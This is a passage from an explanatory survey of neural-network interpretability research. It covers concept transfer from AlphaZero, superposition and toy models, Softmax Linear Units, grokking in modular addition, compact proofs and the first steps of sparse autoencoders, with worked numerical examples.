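Most people in these experiments spent a few minutes on a model with a handful of inputs, and their answers had no consequences. An engineer auditing a large language model might have years of training and several weeks for the work, and could switch off parts of the network to test an idea. The experiments can't show whether, or how much, a simpler model would help that engineer.

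One study did use experts and a powerful network, although their expertise was in chess, not neural networks. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind chess program that learned to play far better than any person without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. The method is post-hoc because it did not simplify or retrain AlphaZero.

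Their journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how they found the ideas. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring many possible sequences of moves, so they compared the sequence it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for a direction with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

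v · (activations in the preferred sequence) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected sequence)

at every step. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. For concepts about preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many directions could satisfy these conditions without being useful, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Examples of it had to help another AI program play similar positions better, and it had to contain information characteristic of AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would press on, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

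The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. No one explained the concepts to them in words. Each player's score is the share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's moves.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
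| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles in each of the three phases, so the gains come to five, three, two and one extra puzzles. Each player was compared only with their own earlier score, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues mention differences in difficulty and players' tendency to overthink.

If the gains are real, people can learn something from a complex network that nobody has simplified. The players learned a skill that let them anticipate some of AlphaZero's choices, but it would not let them predict what would happen if someone changed part of the network. The researchers struggled to describe the concepts without oversimplifying them, though the players' comments suggested that they understood some of the plans. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a book excerpt in MIT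 Technology Review, notes that it is difficult to judge how complete this understanding was, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

Existing human vocabulary may not describe well what such networks do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

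### Naming a feature and predicting it

Researchers who study features inside networks usually describe them in words, and a recent study tested how useful those descriptions are. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed 16 people images that strongly activated a feature in a vision model and asked them to describe what it responded to. The participants then predicted how active the feature would be in each part of new images, on a scale from 0 to 2. Gemma, a Google language model, did a similar task using written captions of the image parts. The study scored predictions by their correlation with the actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

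| Feature | Gemma | Average person | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Most people identified branches and water correctly, but they found the predictions much harder and disagreed widely about them. The feature was completely inactive in six of the 20 test images, and only seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had also written more detailed descriptions. A description can therefore be correct but still not specify when the feature will respond.

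Two features are too few to show how readable such features are in general. Chiaburu and colleagues used the human results mainly to check the automated score. People's scores and Gemma's had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images, but with so few images the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. They then applied the automated score to 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The score was not strongly correlated with any of the standard measures, including how few features were active at once and how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the original activations.

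## 2020–2022: superposition and an activation function meant to remove it

A neuron is easiest to describe if it responds to only one thing. Hinton could label most of the six hidden units he plotted in his family-tree network, but nobody knew how often units could be labeled in a network with thousands of them. In 2020 a group at OpenAI reported that many neurons in a large image network had a clear meaning and that others responded to several unrelated things. Their explanation for the mixed neurons, superposition, led researchers to try redesigning language models so that each neuron would have one meaning.

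### Readable and mixed neurons in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. After thousands of hours, they believed the typical neuron responds to something a person can understand. Their best example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one angle, and together they cover every angle.

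They checked this label in several ways. Photographs that strongly activated a detector contained curves at the expected angle, and so did artificial images adjusted by computer to activate it as much as possible. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually switched off and the next one switched on. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. These checks did not rule out rare or weak responses to something else.

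The circuits that connected readable neurons often made sense too. One neuron detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The network also had separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways inhibited each other, then fed into neurons that responded to heads facing either way.

One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The artificial images that activated it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers revisited this conclusion in 2026. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, make circuits hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25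 possible relationships.

The network had already separated cars from everything else in its car detector, but in the next layer it spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons for more important features and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

### Five features in two dimensions

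Olah continued this work at Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store more features than they have dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that gives each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions can store far more features, but each feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others, an effect called interference.

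The input to their network was a list x of invented features. Each feature was zero with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that stands for one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of those directions, and b is a bias. Training minimised

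loss = sum over all features of importance × (x − x′)²

With five features of different importance and only two numbers in h, the solution depended on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

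To see how much interference a pentagon causes, take five directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart, with no bias. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
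| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the squared errors add up to 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 1.5. The ReLU removes the negative readings and cuts this to about 0.19. A network that stored only two of the five features, at right angles, would have an error of 0 when one of those two was on and 1 when one of the other three was, for an average of 0.6. Compared with that network, the pentagon does much worse without a ReLU and much better with one.

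The version without the ReLU would do no better with another arrangement of the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the total interference among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, d × (d − m) / m. For five directions in a plane, this limit is 7.5, or 1.5 per feature, which the pentagon achieves. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, a slightly negative bias also removed some of the remaining positive interference.

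The pentagon fails when two features that aren't adjacent are on together. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions add up to a short arrow in exactly feature 2's direction. The network then outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is off, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are on.

### Why rare features favour superposition

This happens less often when the features are rarer. If each of the five is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each is on 10% of the time, and to about 0.1% if each is on 1% of the time.

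Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off exactly for two features that share a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores their difference:

h = feature 1 − feature 2

A positive h means feature 1 is on, and a negative h means feature 2 is on. This fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both appear to be off. If each feature is on with probability p, this happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². If the network instead stores feature 1 perfectly and always outputs 0 for feature 2, the expected error is p.

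| Probability that each feature is on | Error if they share | Error if only one is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.

Language has an enormous number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the group, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. They expected that removing superposition from a language model would be possible but would make it much less capable for a given number of neurons.

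They were less sure about the loss for a given amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few for each input, so it could give rare features their own neurons without running them all every time. They also warned that it was "very unclear" which of their results would carry over from toy networks to real ones.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

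Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is only one possible explanation for them. If two features are stored in two neurons, one each, and we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and the features can be recovered, rather than by how individual neurons respond.

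Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues arguing that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that finding polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition caused them.

In language models, some of the apparent mixing may come from words with several meanings. The same neurons may fire for a river bank and a savings bank because the word is the same. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined 407 such words in nine language models. It found that standard measures respond more to a shared word than to a shared meaning, and attributed only a small remainder of the overlap to superposition.

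### Softmax Linear Units

Three months before the toy-model paper, many of the same researchers had tried to reduce superposition in real language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers. The usual choice, GeLU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that treats each neuron separately. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

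SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Take a layer of four neurons with the values (4, 1, 4, 1):

1. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6.
2. Dividing by this total gives 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024.
3. Multiplying by the original values gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

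The large values shrink by half and the small ones almost disappear. SoLU also shrinks a feature less when it has a neuron to itself. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but is spread over four neurons, and SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that length. This was meant to make training line up features with single neurons.

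With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The researchers then added layer normalisation after the SoLU. This step subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, and adding it recovered almost all of the lost performance. In models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the SoLU version performed like an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. It was better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but showed no consistent trend across tests. Training slowed by less than 1%.

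To measure interpretability, some of the researchers rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 passages of text that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

| Model | Interpretable, ordinary | Interpretable, SoLU |
|---|---|---|
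| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

They rated only 60 neurons from each model, so the difference at 64 layers is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. They suggested that the largest model's neurons might represent more sophisticated ideas, which people need longer to recognise. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two versions, so the activation function was responsible for only part of the gain.

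The SoLU models did make some layers easier to explore. The researchers had made almost no progress with early MLP layers in ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons for particular words in particular languages. Three neurons responded to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Its output weights made the model more likely to predict other base64-like text next, which supported the label without relying on reading examples.

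### What layer normalisation let through

Layer normalisation partly undoes what SoLU does. Softmax divides every value in the layer by the same total, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. So, writing LN for layer normalisation,

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × eˣ)

The softmax total affects the values before normalisation, which the raters looked at, but not what later layers receive. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes its activations small, but normalisation can enlarge them again when no single neuron is strongly active.

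To look for such hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. The test was informal and not blinded, but the difference was large. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to see and others harder. Someone who looked only at the values before normalisation could wrongly believe they had found every feature.

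"Softmax Linear Units" also presents the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when normalisation let those features through again. But the researchers had originally added normalisation because they expected it to improve training, which could also explain some of the recovery.

Another weakness of the ratings is that they covered only strong activations. In the toy models, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, so a neuron could seem to represent a single feature if only its strongest activations were checked. In a note added to the paper later, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about the measure and that it was probably a poor guide for designing models. The rise from 35% to 60% shows that people could describe the strong activations of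 more neurons, but not that those neurons had only one meaning.

### Readable toy networks at no extra loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a case where readability cost nothing. A monosemantic neuron is one that responds to a single feature. They compressed 512 invented features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were on at once. They scored each neuron as

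monosemanticity = strongest response to any one feature / sum of its responses to all features

A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.9. A neuron had to score above 0.999 to count as monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss but worked in very different ways. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what the most polysemantic networks were doing, even though they knew every feature in advance.

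The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them off when interference produced a weak signal. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1 and let them drift slowly towards zero during the first half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with no increase in loss. About 65 neurons remained polysemantic, but the researchers could explain what these neurons did. Together, the neurons slightly raised the output for each feature in proportion to the feature's strength.

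The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and better with more than 512, but more neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but the resulting networks did worse than fully connected ones that used the same amount. The approach also stopped working when features were common, with almost no monosemantic neurons left once the average input contained about twice as many active features as the 64 available dimensions.

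### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

By 2023 Anthropic's researchers had given up on designing fully monosemantic language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe trying several ways to limit how many neurons were active at once, including training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Limiting activity to one neuron rules out superposition, because a feature cannot spread over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

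They illustrate the reason with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by a different token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(probability given to the correct token), so the loss is 0 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. The rest of the time, it has to divide its prediction equally among three tokens:

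loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always narrows the answer down to two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives more accurate predictions, even though there is no superposition. Training therefore favours a neuron that gives some information about every case over one that identifies a single case perfectly.

With squared error, both versions of this neuron have an average loss of 0.5, so training favors neither. Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, which may be part of why they could make networks monosemantic without raising the loss. Bricken and colleagues accept that their argument need not apply to models trained with squared error, but language models are not trained that way.

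The example also depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, a model could give one to each feature and predict perfectly. The shortage is realistic, since language probably has far more useful features than any affordable model has neurons. But the argument doesn't show how much worse a model would predict if its neurons were made only somewhat easier to interpret, or that polysemantic neurons are useless for tracing a computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later challenged the assumption that researchers need to replace these neurons with something else in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

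The toy-model paper had also suggested training a model normally and looking for the directions of its features afterwards, a problem mathematicians call dictionary learning. This does not reduce the model's capability, but researchers have to find a very large number of unknown directions and show that the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues took this approach, using sparse autoencoders to search for the directions.

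## From 2022: very small networks explained in full

Nobody can list every feature of a large language model, let alone check an explanation of all of them. Some researchers have instead trained networks small enough to explain completely, usually on arithmetic tasks. These tasks have few possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on every one and see exactly where an explanation fails. Unlike the toy models of superposition, whose designers chose the features in advance, these networks learn their own representation of the task.

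### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had 512 MLP neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. There are 12,769 possible sums, and it trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. It got nearly all the sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

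The network turned out to treat numbers as angles. At what Nanda and colleagues call frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round a circle, or about 44.6°. For 100 + 20, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the two angles. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (−0.77, 0.64) and (−0.99, 0.14).
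2. Add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (0.67, −0.74), which is the angle 312.2°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 312.2°. The number 7 is at 312.2°, so it scores 1.

One circle isn't enough, because 15 is at 309.0° and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation at five frequencies and adds the scores. With equal weight for each frequency, the totals for three possible answers are:

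| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence came from weights, activations and ablations. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the weights that encode the inputs, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons' activations according to these patterns, the sine and cosine of the summed angle explained 93–98% of the variation in the results.

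Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. So the explanation was right about which parts the network needed and which it didn't.

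It also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network at earlier stages of training, reasoning that this would disrupt calculated answers but not memorised ones. The circular calculation began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before accuracy on new sums jumped, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this gradual progress. The jump came while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised.

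### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and reported that a small change to the network produced a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally. Attention in those networks could only average the two points on the circle, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply their coordinates.

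A clock face shows how averaging can work. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2 on the clock. The point halfway between the numbers in each pair lies on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Every other total has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. This method, called the Pizza algorithm, fails for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

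The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores, where w sets the frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the networks with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in such a network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That circle alone got 32.8% of sums right, and three circles together got 91.4%, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. All the networks in this comparison were 100% accurate on the held-out test sums, so it was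 impossible to tell from accuracy which method a network used.

Neither account explained how the MLP neurons did their part of the calculation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked this out for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate an integral that equals two thirds of cos(w(a + b − c)). Yip and colleagues also found that the networks used extra circles at twice the main frequencies to compensate for opposite numbers, which made a Pizza network's scores look more like a Clock's.

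In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped the neurons that shared a frequency and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers. Networks with normal and fixed attention both produced the flat disc expected from averaging, and so did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They also trained 703 networks of each type. In both types, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together, which should happen only in a Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which is a good approximation but not exact. Researchers agree about the circles, but three years later they still disagree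 about how this small network combines them.

Modular multiplication had seemed harder to explain because the networks appeared to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they appeared to do so only because researchers had looked for patterns suited to addition. Multiplication turns into addition if we replace each number with its logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 is 3⁷, which is 3. With the numbers arranged by their logarithms, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups.

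### Thousands of explanations for one network

Clock and Pizza are only two candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 for their exclusive-or network, counting each labelling of each working circuit separately. Most of these were incompatible, because they described different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different neurons. Of all the networks they trained on simple logic functions, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid way of placing an algorithm in the network, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

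Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Some of these explanations may describe the same mechanism in different ways, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue is true of Clock and Pizza. But they all pass the usual tests, so choosing between them requires a stricter one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

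### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed testing an explanation of a network by using it to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less work. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation omits.

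Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever they attended to. Given 9, 10, 11 and 12, a network puts about 71% of its attention on 12, so it outputs 12.

One of the proofs used the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the input 5, 9, 20, 14, where 20 is the largest number and 14 comes last. The network must be right on this input if it is right on every input that ends in 14 and combines 20 and 14 with just one of the other two numbers, 5 or 9. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also used the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

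| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the link between attention and size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The choice of proof did not affect the networks' actual accuracy. The figures are lower for simpler descriptions because the researchers could guarantee less of that accuracy. For proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention depended more purely on size, so more faithful explanations do tend to give better guarantees with this method.

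The main obstacle was noise, the small errors introduced by simplifying each weight matrix. In practice these errors did not build up, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why. They therefore had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which could reduce the guarantee almost to zero. They suspect that often no such short argument exists, which would be a serious problem in a network with many layers.

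Compact proofs can still help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied them to rival explanations of networks that learn operations similar to modular addition. One explanation gave useful guarantees for most of the networks, while an older one had gaps that made it hard to turn into a compact proof.

### Testing the tools on a microprocessor

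Researchers can also test their tools on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They used a complete simulation of its 3,510 transistors to start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

First they disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were essential to only one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

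Other methods were also misleading. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of them directly helped set it. A method that summarises activity along a few main directions did find the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, a process engineering students learn from textbooks.

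Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they ablate neurons, look for inputs that activate them or search for important directions. Jonas and Kording recommended trying such methods on known systems first, since a method that fails on a simple chip is unlikely to succeed on a brain. They also thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The modular addition network performs only one operation, which may be partly why ablation worked so well on it. Hu and colleagues note that in language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, so the effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the model responds.

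### When 432 parameters are too many

Even a small network can be hard to explain. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. At that point, the largest one ARC thought it more or less understood had 32 parameters. It had worked hard on one with 432 parameters without fully understanding it.

ARC's standard requires estimating a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as testing random inputs would with the same amount of computation. For a network with ten parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

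The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far while leaving one number out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they still couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own design.

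The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters, but it was easier to understand because mathematicians already had a compact way to describe what it does, using sines and cosines.

### From small networks to large ones

Induction heads are the best-known finding from very small networks that also held in larger ones. Elhage and colleagues found them in 2021 in two-layer transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kowalski" and later "Anna" again. A head in the first layer stores, at the position of "Kowalski", the information that "Anna" came before it. At the second "Anna", a head in the next layer uses that information to locate "Kowalski" and copy it as the prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then found heads that behaved this way in models with up to 13 billion parameters.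 Their evidence that these heads help models learn from earlier text was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

The circles used for modular addition also appear in larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and two other models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a linear increase. In GPT-J, some MLP layers build the helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. The paper concludes that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But a Pizza network also ends up with the sine and cosine of the summed angle, so finding the helix for the answer doesn't show which algorithm produced it.

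Zhong and colleagues found that even the circles are less common in slightly deeper networks. About 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, compared with only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines, complicated curves or other arrangements that nobody had explained. Their definition of a circle was strict, and Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results at different depths, so the difference may be partly due to measurement or training. The monosemantic toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues are a clearer example of a result that did not carry over, because Anthropic's researchers could not get a similar one in language models.

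## From 2023: sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers had failed to train language models with readable neurons, so from 2023 they left the model unchanged and trained a second, more readable network to copy part of what it does. The copy is a surrogate model, like a TREPAN tree or a LIME explanation. But it imitates activations inside the original network, not just its final output, so researchers can substitute the imitated activations for the real ones at one point in the network and measure how much worse its predictions become.

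### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one point in a model and rewrites them as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of the original activations. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, x is the list of the model's activations and f is the list of feature activations:

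f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b₂) + b₁)

x′ = W₂f + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are biases, Wₑ contains the encoder's weights, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training minimises

loss = sum of (x − x′)² + λ × sum of f

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges a price λ for every unit of feature activation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The decoder's bias is zero, and the encoder calculates:

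A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−0.4) = 0

B: ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) = ReLU(−0.8) = 0

C: ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.1) = ReLU(1.9) = 1.9

The decoder outputs 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), and the squared errors add up to 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.19 and the loss is 0.20. Setting A to 1.2 and B to 1.6 would reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty would be 0.28. Training therefore favours the description that uses only C, even though it is slightly less accurate.

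If the model uses C as a unit, this is the description a researcher wants. But the loss only rewards short, accurate descriptions. It doesn't depend on whether C means anything to a person or on what later layers do with it, so researchers have to test both separately.

### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

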